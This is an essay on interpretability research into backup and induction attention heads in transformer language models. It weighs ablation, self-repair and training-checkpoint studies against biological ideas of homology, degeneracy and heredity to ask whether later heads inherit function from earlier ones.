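Induction heads also seem to depend on shared previous-token heads in models with about a billion parameters. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight or nine previous-token heads cut the score on an induction task from 4.05% to zero in one model and from 1% to zero in another. In a third, the score fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing randomly chosen heads also lowered it to 1.3%. The scores were low to begin with, so this is fairly weak evidence that induction heads in larger models could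 help each other in the same indirect way.

Starting weights appear to strongly affect which heads acquire the function. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares models with 144 heads trained from three random seeds. In ordinary models, 12 different heads became induction heads across the three runs, with no overlap between any two runs. When all three runs began with the same network body, already trained on English, the sets of induction heads overlapped by 83% on average. A shared body isn't always enough, since one trained on artificial sequences of brackets gave an overlap of only 3%. The results from ordinary models suggest that no particular head has to be present for others to become induction heads.

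*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, some heads became much weaker at induction while others became stronger. In the 14-million-parameter version, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. The pattern in the larger model resembles the negative slope in the two-unit example, but it doesn't show that one head's decline caused another's rise. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines two heads in the smaller model that help with ambiguous words. Removing one did more harm early in training, and removing the other did more harm later. Their functions may overlap, but this timing doesn't show that the later head got its function from the earlier one. Head 1 also emerged after Head 3, and it could have learned the task by itself.

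In Singh and colleagues' model, all eight induction heads are in the same layer, so none can respond to another's output. One potentially important difference in GPT-2 small is that some backup heads are in a later layer than all three name movers, so the running sum they read already includes the name movers' output. A signal therefore passes from the primary heads to these backups. According to the weight analysis in *Copy Suppression* (2023), however, this signal tends to stop the backups from attending to the correct name. Since it inhibits the behavior they share with the primary heads, the backups are unlikely to have learned that behavior from it.

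### Would a copied head share the original's quirks?

The best evidence of copying is often a resemblance that serves no purpose. A correct answer shared by two exam papers is weak evidence of copying, but if the papers share a strange misspelling, one pupil probably copied from the other. The same reasoning applies to duplicated genes. Most amino acids have several three-letter codes in DNA, so many differences in a gene's sequence leave the protein unchanged. If two genes use the same codes throughout, even where other codes would produce the same protein, they almost certainly descend from one sequence.

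*Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* recounts a similar argument from Darwin. Useless features, such as a snake's rudimentary pelvis, were powerful evidence of descent because usefulness could not explain them. Dolphins and fish, by contrast, are both streamlined because that shape suits fast swimming, so their resemblance is weak evidence of common ancestry.

The same reasoning works for whole language models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests that compare two models' weights to determine whether the models started from independent random weights or share an origin. One of the tests identified which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used as the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still works after someone retrains individual layers from scratch.

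Attention heads have a very close equivalent of silent DNA. Of a head's four matrices, one, $W_V$, reads information from the running sum into a short internal list (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), and another, $W_O$, writes the contents of that list back to the sum. What the head carries over depends only on their product. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(W_O R^{-1})(R\,W_V) = W_O W_V$$

so one can scramble the 64 internal numbers in endless ways without changing the head's behaviour at all. A head made by copying another's weights would start out with the same arrangement. Heads that start from separate random numbers should have unrelated arrangements, and there is no obvious reason for gradient descent to bring them into line.

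Nobody seems to have compared primary and backup heads in this way. The closest work is *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), which studies GPT-2 small. Each of a head's matrices deals with only a 64-dimensional part, or subspace, of the 768-dimensional running sum. Yamagiwa and colleagues score the overlap between two subspaces from 0 to 64, where 64 means they are identical. Random subspaces average about 5.3. For matrices of the same type, the average over all pairs of heads was 7.65, so the typical pair is far from identical.

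They then checked whether heads with the same role overlap more than other pairs do. For the two matrices that determine where a head attends, a pair of the eight backups scored higher than a pair that did not share this role 92% and 93% of the time. The figure was 75% for $W_V$ and 33% for $W_O$, and chance would be 50%. The backups therefore seem to attend to similar things but write their results to rather different places.

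Yamagiwa and colleagues scored the name movers and the backups as separate groups, so the figures don't show how closely a backup resembles a primary head. The backups are all in the last three layers, and this model's attention-related matrices overlap more in later layers whatever the heads do. A different similarity measure gave 0.80 for $W_O$ instead of 0.33. Their overlap score also ignores how a head arranges its 64 internal numbers, the detail most likely to reveal copying.

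Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made a similar comparison in a model with 67 million parameters. Several heads in one of its layers attend to the previous token. They compared the products $W_O W_V$, which determine what each head carries over, and found that all but one pair were about as similar as random matrices. They suggest that the heads may share the job to carry more information than one head could. If so, these heads are less redundant than they appear. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also works from weights, and classifies all three name movers in GPT-2 small as heads that copy names. But parallel training explains this resemblance in function as well as copying does.

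Even if primary and backup heads turned out to share quirks, the quirks could have a common source. Singh and colleagues trained a network whose first layer was taken from another, fully trained network. It learned much faster when the two networks had started from the same random weights. Each network apparently develops its own arbitrary way of passing information from the first layer to the second. Two heads in one network could therefore share a quirk because both had adapted to the same first layer.

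A detail of Head 3 might reach Head 1 indirectly, through the first layer. Head 3's starting weights could influence which directions in the running sum the first layer uses, and Head 1 could then learn to read from those directions too. In that case, a different Head 3 would have produced a correspondingly different Head 1. Godfrey-Smith accepts indirect copying, so this might count as copying of that one detail, although Head 1 would still not owe its function to Head 3. One could test this by changing only Head 3's starting weights, retraining the network, and checking whether the other heads' directions change correspondingly. Each run would take a few minutes on the small model, but no one seems to have tried it.

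### Unrelated enzymes and repeated body parts

Biology also has parts that do the same thing although neither is a copy of the other, such as unrelated enzymes that catalyze the same chemical reaction. Omelchenko, Galperin and colleagues (2010), in *Non-homologous isofunctional enzymes*, identified 185 reactions with two or more enzymes that appear to have no common ancestor. For instance, superoxide dismutases protect cells against a reactive form of oxygen. They have three main forms, one containing copper and zinc, one manganese or iron, and one nickel, which fold into entirely different shapes. The bacterium *E. coli* has two of the three.

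Omelchenko and colleagues relied on the enzymes' shapes because genetic sequences can be misleading. An earlier search had listed 105 reactions whose enzymes seemed unrelated because their sequences had no detectable similarity, but in 28 of these cases the enzymes later turned out to be related. Over enough time, two genes can lose almost every trace of a common origin. Long training might in principle erase the signs of copying between two heads in the same way, so it could be hard to tell from their finished weights alone whether one was copied from the other. But researchers can follow a network throughout training, and ordinary training has no step that copies one head's weights into another.

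The second case is serial homology, the relationship between repeated parts of one body, such as teeth or vertebrae. *Evidence against tetrapod-wide digit identities and for a limited frame shift* defines these parts as products of a common developmental programme. Fingers, for example, begin as clumps of cartilage-forming cells. Their spacing comes from the kind of process Alan Turing proposed, in which chemicals spread through a tissue and react with each other to form a repeating pattern. No finger is the template for the next. The fingers can then stay alike, or become distinct as different genes become active in them.

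Serial homology seems the better match for attention heads. According to *The pseudobranch of jawed vertebrates is a mandibular arch-derived gill*, serially repeated parts differ from parts that are only superficially alike in that the same developmental mechanism produced them. The same program creates all the heads in a model to one design, and the same training process shapes them at the same time, whereas unrelated enzymes have different structures and long, separate histories.

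The match isn't perfect, because an embryo inherits genes that have produced fingers for millions of years, whereas nothing in the training program specifies an induction head or a name mover. The program only computes an error that such a head would reduce. The heads are more like the enzymes, which came to do the same job from different starting points because the job was useful. Omelchenko and colleagues think some of the enzymes came from families that already acted on similar substances, much as some heads start with weights that happen to suit a particular function.

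Some biologists see a kind of ancestry in serial homology. *A Phenomenological and Dynamic View of Homology* compares it to one lineage splitting into two. The front pair of fins evolved before the rear pair, and the rear pair seems to have arisen when an existing developmental mechanism began operating in a new place. On this view, one repeated part can be older than another and the two can share a history. The heads of GPT-2 small have no such history, since all 144 were there from the start. Such a history does exist in models that developers enlarge during training by duplicating layers. In these models, most of the strongest induction heads come from copies of earlier ones, according to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026).

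## What happens when a head is removed, and is anything passed on?

When an ablation removes the primary heads' output, the backup heads write more and the model still answers "Mary". This can look like inheritance, even if the backup heads learned their function without copying it. But the ablation doesn't change the weights, so anything the primary heads pass on at that point would have to travel in the running sum, which lasts only while the model processes one text. On the next text, without the ablation, the model behaves as it did before.

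### Where the recovery comes from

To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda start from a head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to the correct word's logit. If nothing else in the model responded to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

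Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In 2026, Gong and colleagues did similar accounting for the name-completion task. They ran GPT-2 small on four batches of 96 sentences and replaced the outputs of the three primary heads with zeros. The gap between the two names' logits fell by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, although the three heads had been contributing 2.52 of it. The gap fell by 5% in Wang and colleagues' original experiment, which used average outputs instead of zeros.

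| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Primary heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Rest of the model (by subtraction) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Total** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

When the primary heads are removed, the backups' contribution roughly triples, but they account for only about half of the recovery. The other half comes from heads that, taken together, had been pushing against the right answer. Removal therefore has at least two effects, and studies of other models have found more.

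### Backups that already attend to the right name

One of the eight backups, a head in the eleventh layer, shows the first mechanism clearly. In the intact model it already gives 29% of its attention to the correct name, but it adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. When the primary heads are removed, it adds 0.21. A randomly chosen head's contribution stays near zero.

The other backups are similar. In the intact model they give the correct name 19% of their attention on average, while other heads give it 3%. The primary heads seem to restrain the backups through the inhibiting signal that *Copy Suppression* describes. Without the name movers, the backups attend to the name more and therefore write it more strongly.

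Backup heads respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the primary heads' output in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%. The output of randomly chosen heads barely changed. The backups' extra output also affects the answer. When the experimenters removed the primary heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of what the backups had added, probably because other components then compensated for the backups.

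Gong and colleagues' main aim was to find backups that nobody has identified yet. The difficulty is that a backup can look useless in the intact model, since removing it changes little. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each candidate head twice, once on its own and once after the primary heads. It then ranks the heads by how much their importance grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after the primaries} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

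The "effect" is how much the model's predictions change over its whole vocabulary. The standard score for such a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. The method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone and 0.5 for guessing. Only four of the eight known backups are in the method's top eight, but some of the other four heads there may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed.

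The experimenters tested whether the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads or to damage in general. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and shifted the model's predictions. When they removed these sets instead, the method found the known backups with an AUC of only about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the primary heads, which fits the extra damage caused by removing both groups together.

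### Heads and layers that oppose the answer less

Much of the contribution from the other 133 heads probably comes from two of them. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyzed a head in GPT-2 small that mainly makes the model less likely to repeat a word. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. When they do, this head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

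In the name-completion task, the same head lowers the logit of "Mary", because "Mary" is both an earlier word and the current prediction. A second head in the last layer does the same, but neither is strong enough to change the answer. Once the primary heads stop writing "Mary", there is less to suppress, so the two heads attend to the name less and subtract less from its logit. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the recovery among later heads to these two. If the same share held in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the pair would account for about three quarters of the change among the 133 heads. This estimate is rough because the two studies may have ablated the heads differently.

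The MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately, can also lower the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues studied this in 2023 with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated an entire attention layer at a time, replacing its output with what the layer produces for other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and many later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. At the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

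How much attention layers and MLPs each contributed to the recovery depended on where the ablation was. After ablations in earlier layers, other attention layers did much of the compensating. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the recovery came from MLPs erasing less. The name "Hydra effect" fits this kind of recovery least well, because nothing new grows to replace what was removed.

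Rushing and Nanda explain the arithmetic with a simple case. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect is $x$, but removing it also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The $0.7x$ difference counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the early component's function.

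A 2024 study traced some of the compensation for a removed head to individual neurons in the MLPs. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons in each MLP, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most. But in a smaller model, the neurons responsible varied from text to text, and no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases. The compensation therefore comes from a changing set of neurons that happened to be opposing the head, rather than from a fixed backup.

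### Rescaling

The fourth source of recovery is layer normalization, a general step that divides the running sum by a number proportional to its overall size before the transformer turns it into logits. A head that strongly predicts a word usually points in the same general direction as much of the rest of the sum, so removing the head tends to make the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of the remaining contributions on the logits.

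If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A small change in the divisor can have this effect because it scales the whole logit, most of which came from other components.

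In the last attention layer of a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair that only the rescaling can explain. That layer works in parallel with the last MLP, so no head or MLP comes after the ablated head. Averaged over many layers and several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because self-repair varied so much between texts that they had to limit the individual percentages to between 0 and 100.

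The backups in GPT-2 small become more important mostly for reasons other than rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling divisors at their original values, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the other heads became less important on average. The known backups then stood out even more clearly, with an AUC of 0.983.

### Layers that correct one another without any ablation

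*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of this compensation is part of how transformers normally work, rather than a response that appears only when an experimenter breaks something. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum in intact models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous one had added, particularly in the first two thirds of the model. The average similarity was about −0.2, and some pairs of layers were as low as −0.4. Unrelated random lists as long as those in their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, would typically be within about 0.02 of zero.

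Training produces this pattern. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had started to appear by 21%. When the experimenters varied one layer's contribution from zero to double its normal strength, the next layer opposed it roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, most noticeably in the earlier layers. This looks very much like self-repair, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that it may have a separate cause.

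They suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations of a word and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this idea directly. GPT-2 is one of the two families in which they found no such pattern, so the pattern can't explain why GPT-2 small still outputs "Mary". In the other families, however, later layers already depend on what earlier layers write and often counteract it. Removing an early contribution would then also remove some of that counteraction, whether or not the model has a backup for the contribution.

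### Setting something off and being copied

Removing the primary heads causes the backups to do more of what the primary heads did. Causation and resemblance are not always enough for copying, however. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber criticized memetics, the theory that culture consists of replicators called memes, which spread from mind to mind roughly as genes spread through populations. He argued that a chain of causes can link very similar cultural items without any of them inheriting anything from the one before.

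On Sperber's account, $B$ is a replication of $A$ only if:

1. $A$ helped to cause $B$,
2. $B$ resembles $A$ in the relevant respects, and
3. the process that produced $B$ got the information responsible for the resemblance from $A$.

Imagine two music players, both loaded at the factory with the same song. The second has a sensor that starts it when it detects music, so when the first player starts, the second plays the same song. The first player caused the second to play, but the second copied nothing from it. It would have played the same song if a dog's bark had set off the sensor. If the second player had instead recorded the first and played the recording back, a wrong note in the first would reappear in the second.

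Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate also requires the earlier thing to account for the similarity. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, who wanted a definition that covered genes, prions, computer viruses and memes, made causation only one of four conditions. Sperber's version is especially useful for ablation because it specifies what is missing when one thing merely triggers another.

The backups meet the first two conditions fairly well. Removing the primary heads causes the backups' extra output, and that output resembles what the primary heads used to write. (The case is slightly odd because the cause is a head's absence.) But the information responsible for the resemblance was already in the backups' own weights before the removal. Those weights make a backup attend to the name that occurs only once and raise the logit of whichever name it attends to.

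One can therefore identify backups without removing the primary heads. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by how much attention they give the correct name in the intact model identifies backups with an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the ablation method. Gong and colleagues also looked for heads that attended to the correct name, had weights suited to copying names, and contributed little in the intact model, and they found five. Three were among Wang and colleagues' eight backups, and the other two also responded when the primary heads were removed.

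A toy model from McGrath and colleagues makes the same point in algebra. A text supplies a value $u$. An early component normally passes it on as $x = u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. A later component that repairs the loss of the early one behaves like this:

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the early component fails, the later one supplies $u$. It gets $u$ from the text, and $x$ only determines *whether* it does so. In the other case, erasure, the later component computes $f = -x$. Its output contains information about the early component, but with the sign reversed, so the more the early component writes, the more the later one subtracts. The variation test requires a change in the same direction, so erasure fails it. The gradual response of the backups in GPT-2 small also fails, because they write more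 as the primary heads write less.

Patrawala and colleagues' results include a harder case. Where one layer corrected another, the next layer almost exactly reversed some of the strongest parts of the earlier layer's contribution but reinforced others, adding roughly half as much again. If the earlier layer writes more in a reinforced direction, so does the next. This passes the variation test, and the next layer does copy a signal, as a name mover copies a name. But its own weights determine which signals it amplifies, and copying a signal does not give it the earlier layer's ability to produce that signal.

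Defenders of memetics have not accepted Sperber's argument. One of his examples was laughter, which spreads through a room even though people don't learn how to laugh from whoever laughed first. *More Memetic Misunderstandings* replies that imitation doesn't need to explain the details of a laugh, any more than DNA needs to explain a hairstyle. This is a fair limit on Sperber's argument, because other parts of culture could be copied even if laughter isn't. Similarly, if an ablation only triggers the backup heads, copying could still happen elsewhere in the network, but the backups' response to the ablation isn't evidence of copying.

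### Has a role changed hands?

The best reply is that inheritance doesn't always involve copying. When a president dies, the vice-president inherits the office, although nothing about the president is copied. Perhaps the backups likewise inherit the role of writing the answer from the primary heads. The matched-heads experiment seems to support this, because the backups take over from these three heads and not from any others that matter equally to the task.

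For a role to pass from one holder to the next, the new holder should not already have had it. But the backups were contributing 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation, almost a quarter as much as the primary heads, and on some ordinary text they move names even when every head is intact. Ablation changes how much of a shared job each head does. That change disappears as soon as the experimenter stops ablating, which makes it a weak case of inheritance.

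The role would also have to come from the previous holder, but the evidence suggests that it comes from earlier layers. Rushing and Nanda replaced the backups' usual input with the running sum that the name movers receive, and the backups began to move names. Both groups seem to respond to the same cue from earlier layers, which signals that a name needs moving. Normally the name movers respond first, and their output suppresses the backups. But the substitute input also lacks everything the name movers had added to the sum, so the test can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of removing the suppression.

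Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, on which the running sum is a draft answer and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. If an early head doesn't do a job, a later head can still do it. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculative and mention evidence against it. For instance, the heads that attend to the previous token, and the induction heads that depend on them, don't seem to be repaired in this way. Where the hypothesis holds, the remaining error explains why backup heads take over the job, and no head has to pass anything to another.

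There is no clear successor either. About half of the recovery in GPT-2 small comes from outside the eight backups, and much of that probably comes from two heads that normally make "Mary" less likely. After the removal, these heads suppress "Mary" less, but they don't take over the role of writing it.

The most direct test would be to make the primary heads write "Susan", a third name in the text, instead of "Mary". If the backups took their task from the primary heads, they should start to favour "Susan" too. The weights analyzed in *Copy Suppression* suggest that they would favour "Susan" less, because backups attend less to whichever name the primary heads have copied.

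A related experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The experimenters deleted the part of the ablation's effect on later heads that corresponds directly to the correct name's logit. Most of the backups responded almost as they had before, so whatever signal controls them is mostly separate from the part of the name movers' output that makes "Mary" the answer. The rest of that output could still represent the name in some other form, and nobody has fully worked out what it contains.

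It is therefore reasonable to say that a role has passed from some heads to others if this only means that some now do more of the work and others do less. A reserve goalkeeper takes over from an injured first-choice goalkeeper in the same sense. But the reserve learned to save penalties through their own training, and both goalkeepers defend the same goal because the coach assigned them to it. Biological heredity concerns where such abilities come from. It also requires offspring, and an ablation produces none, since the model only goes from 144 working heads to 141 during the ablation.

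### Redundancy, degeneracy and feedback

The ablation experiments show that the system is robust, meaning that it keeps working when some of its parts fail. The parts with overlapping functions could be identical, which is called strict redundancy, or differ in structure, which is called degeneracy.

The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, who did much to popularize the term "degeneracy" in 2001, added that degenerate parts may do the same thing in one context and different things in another. One of their standard examples is the genetic code, in which different three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid.

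The backup heads are mostly a case of degeneracy. Four of them come closest to redundancy because they behave much like the primary heads in the intact model. Even these have their own weights, and a small difference in weights can matter in a text unlike the test sentences. The other four attend to different things and overlap with the primary heads only in some situations, which fits Edelman and Gally's description. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, a later attention layer that increases its contribution is probably degenerate too, since it works from a different running sum and may supply only part of what the missing layer did.

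The suppressing heads and the erasing MLPs fit neither category well. Their function opposes that of the primary heads instead of overlapping with it, though a very broad definition of degeneracy might include them because they differ from the heads whose loss they make up for and help to preserve the same output. A better comparison is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. If someone opens a window in a heated room, the thermostat keeps the temperature from falling very far, but it doesn't do the window's job of holding heat in. Rescaling is even less like a backup, because the model applies it to every text and it would amplify a wrong answer in the same way as a right one.

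A system can become robust for reasons other than the usefulness of robustness. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had specifically learned self-repair, but became more doubtful once they saw how much of it came from rescaling. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied damage to the input rather than to the network, and found that small transformers trained only on intact number sequences could often continue sequences with corrupted entries.

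The unevenness of self-repair also suggests that it is a by-product, since a mechanism that existed to replace missing heads should restore roughly what was lost. Rushing and Nanda found that the recovery for a single head varied enormously from one word to the next, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution. When it exceeded that contribution, the model predicted the correct word more strongly without the head than with it.

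## If a function outlasts the heads that carry it, is it inherited?

An ablation is temporary, but training can permanently replace the heads that perform a function. In several language models, heads that learned a function early have lost it by the end of training, while other heads have acquired it and the model can still do the task. This looks more like one generation succeeding another than anything in the ablation experiments does, so it is probably the best case for heredity among heads.

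### Induction heads that come and go

Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are records of the model's weights at different points in training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, used them to follow induction heads in three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. The third, OLMoE, is a "mixture of experts" with seven billion parameters, of which it uses only about one billion for each token. Xu examined ten checkpoints of each ordinary model and eight of OLMoE.

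The test texts were random tokens in which some token A, followed by B, appears again later. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. Xu compared each head's attention to B with its typical attention to other positions, and counted it as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. Xu also screened every head afresh at each checkpoint. Tracing only the finished model's induction heads backwards would miss any that stopped qualifying before training ended.

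Some had dropped out. The table gives the ratios of several heads when induction first appeared and at the end of training. (L7 H15 is head 15 in layer 7, counting from 0.)

| Model | Head | Early ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | L7 H15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | L6 H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | L9 H8 | 25 | 165 |
| Pythia 1B | L5 H7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia 1B | L4 H4 | 172 | 182 |
| OLMo 1B | L12 H8 | 1 | 56 |

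Xu measured the overlap between the first set of induction heads and the final set by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

The overlaps are similar, but only Pythia and OLMoE lost heads that had been strong. In OLMo, two heads joined the original one and none left, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The final sets have only three or four heads, so a single head can change the overlap considerably. When Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Each model is also a single training run, and another run would probably have lost and gained different heads.

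### Do the old heads still matter?

A head's attention pattern is only a rough guide to what it contributes. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that, at early checkpoints, one group of heads in OLMo affected the output before its attention pattern had formed, while in Pythia a pattern appeared before it had any useful effect. A head that has lost the induction pattern might therefore still help with induction.

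Xu tested this by ablating the heads that had dropped out. Pythia had three such heads, and removing them when induction first appeared lowered accuracy on the random-token test by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers, so they had stopped doing the job. All three had become attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text.

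In OLMoE, by contrast, removing the dropouts lowered performance by 10.3 points early on and still lowered it by 4.0 at the end. One of them had become an attention sink and no longer mattered. But the two strongest, L7 H15 and L6 H1, had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. Removing L6 H1 alone lowered performance by 3.1 points, although it no longer showed any induction pattern. According to Xu, finding the earlier occurrence is one step of induction, so these heads changed roles within the same mechanism. A head that had always been a duplicate-token head, and never an induction head, mattered about as much.

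The sizes of these effects support that explanation. Accuracy on this test was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training. Removing the old heads eliminated most of it, as did removing the heads that had joined late, which lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The model therefore seems to need both groups. If the late heads had simply taken over from the early ones, removing the early ones should have had little effect. However, the ablations don't show which heads receive the duplicate-token heads' output, so it isn't certain that the old heads supply the new ones.

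The low accuracy also qualifies the claim that the function "stays". An early loss of more than ten points is possible only if accuracy was above 10% at the time, so on this rather artificial test Pythia and OLMoE were worse at the end than when induction first appeared. Studies of more natural tasks provide better evidence that a function stays stable while the heads that carry it change.

### Name movers and subject–verb agreement

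*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked four tasks, including the name-completion task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main "successor head", which responds to a word such as "Thursday" by raising the score of "Friday", lost that behaviour late in training just as another head became better at it.

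Performance on the tasks hardly dropped, and the overall method for completing names stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady, but they leave open how this "load-balancing" works.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues examined a single task in more detail in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". Pythia 1B learned this within the first 2% of training. It got 99.0% of the test pairs right at that point and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the position before the verb. By about an eighth of the way through training, a head in layer 13 had become the most important and remained so.

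Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten runs they followed of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In each run, the set of three leading heads at the end differed from the set at 2,000 steps.

The new head is in layer 13 and the heads it replaced are in layer 15, so it never receives their output. It therefore can't have taken the information about the subject from them while the model was reading a text. Any influence they had on it must have come through training, which changes all the layers together.

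### What stays in place when the heads change?

The neurons that register whether the subject is singular or plural changed much less than the heads did. At about the time the new head took the lead, a set of 21 neurons was enough to account for at least half of Pythia 1B's agreement behaviour by Yao and colleagues' measures. All 21 had belonged to a larger set earlier in training, and 18 were still in the set at the end. At first, these kinds of neurons mostly affected the verb through one of the layer 15 heads. Later, many worked partly through that head and partly through one in layer 13, and by the end most worked through the layer 13 head.

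A different head can learn to carry the same information because the neurons continue to supply it. The neurons are like two gates in a park. If the path between them floods every winter, people will wear another one across higher ground. The new path joins the same gates and serves the same walkers, but nobody made it by copying the old path.

Induction heads similarly depend on previous-token heads. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an induction head needs the information that previous-token heads write. As long as the previous-token heads remain, a late induction head can get that information from them instead of from an early induction head.

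The error signal also persists. Whenever a model handles repeated text badly, gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve its performance, regardless of which heads were responsible before. Under such steady pressure, a trait can last a long time even if its carriers pass on very little.

In a biological example, *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) gave yeast cells two plasmids, small pieces of DNA that multiply separately from the chromosomes. One made the cells glow red and the other green, and a cell with both looked yellow. Yellow quickly disappeared unless the experimenters selected for it. Selection preserved it, but at first offspring seldom resembled their parents. Over the course of 70 cycles of selection, yellow cells came to produce yellow offspring reliably, because the two plasmids had combined into one. The paper says heredity emerged "as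 a derived property".

For much of that experiment, yellowness lasted because the experimenters kept selecting for it, and heredity at the level of the cell contributed little. (Unlike heads, the plasmids were copying their DNA throughout.) Likewise, the survival of induction or agreement in a language model does not by itself show that late heads inherited it from early ones.

### Heredity as rebuilding

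Some philosophers would call this heredity anyway. Veigl, Suárez and Stencel, in *Does Inheritance Need a Rethink?*, argue that biologists have modelled inheritance too closely on DNA. They begin with the stability of traits, meaning a trait's persistence in a population across generations. They call any process that produces this stability "reconstitution", and copying DNA is only one example. In 2022 they introduced the term "reconstitutor" for a structure that recreates a trait in each generation, whether or not its elements form a line of descent.

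One of their examples is virus resistance in the worm *C. elegans*. An infected worm makes small RNA molecules that destroy the virus's RNA, and its descendants can be resistant too. Veigl and colleagues doubt that a parent can reliably deliver those particular molecules to each descendant, because a cell contains tens of thousands of small RNAs. They describe another possibility, in which small RNAs help to put chemical marks on the material that packages DNA, and those marks promote the production of small RNAs. If the worm erases the marks between generations, the small RNAs can restore them, so the resistance would survive even though the original marks did not.

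Another example is an animal together with its microbes. In many species, the young pick up their microbes from the surroundings, sometimes at random, rather than from their parents. If the combination still produces the same trait generation after generation, Veigl and colleagues see no need for the microbes to descend from those of the parents. Godfrey-Smith would require this descent, because on his view one must be able to tell which individual came from which.

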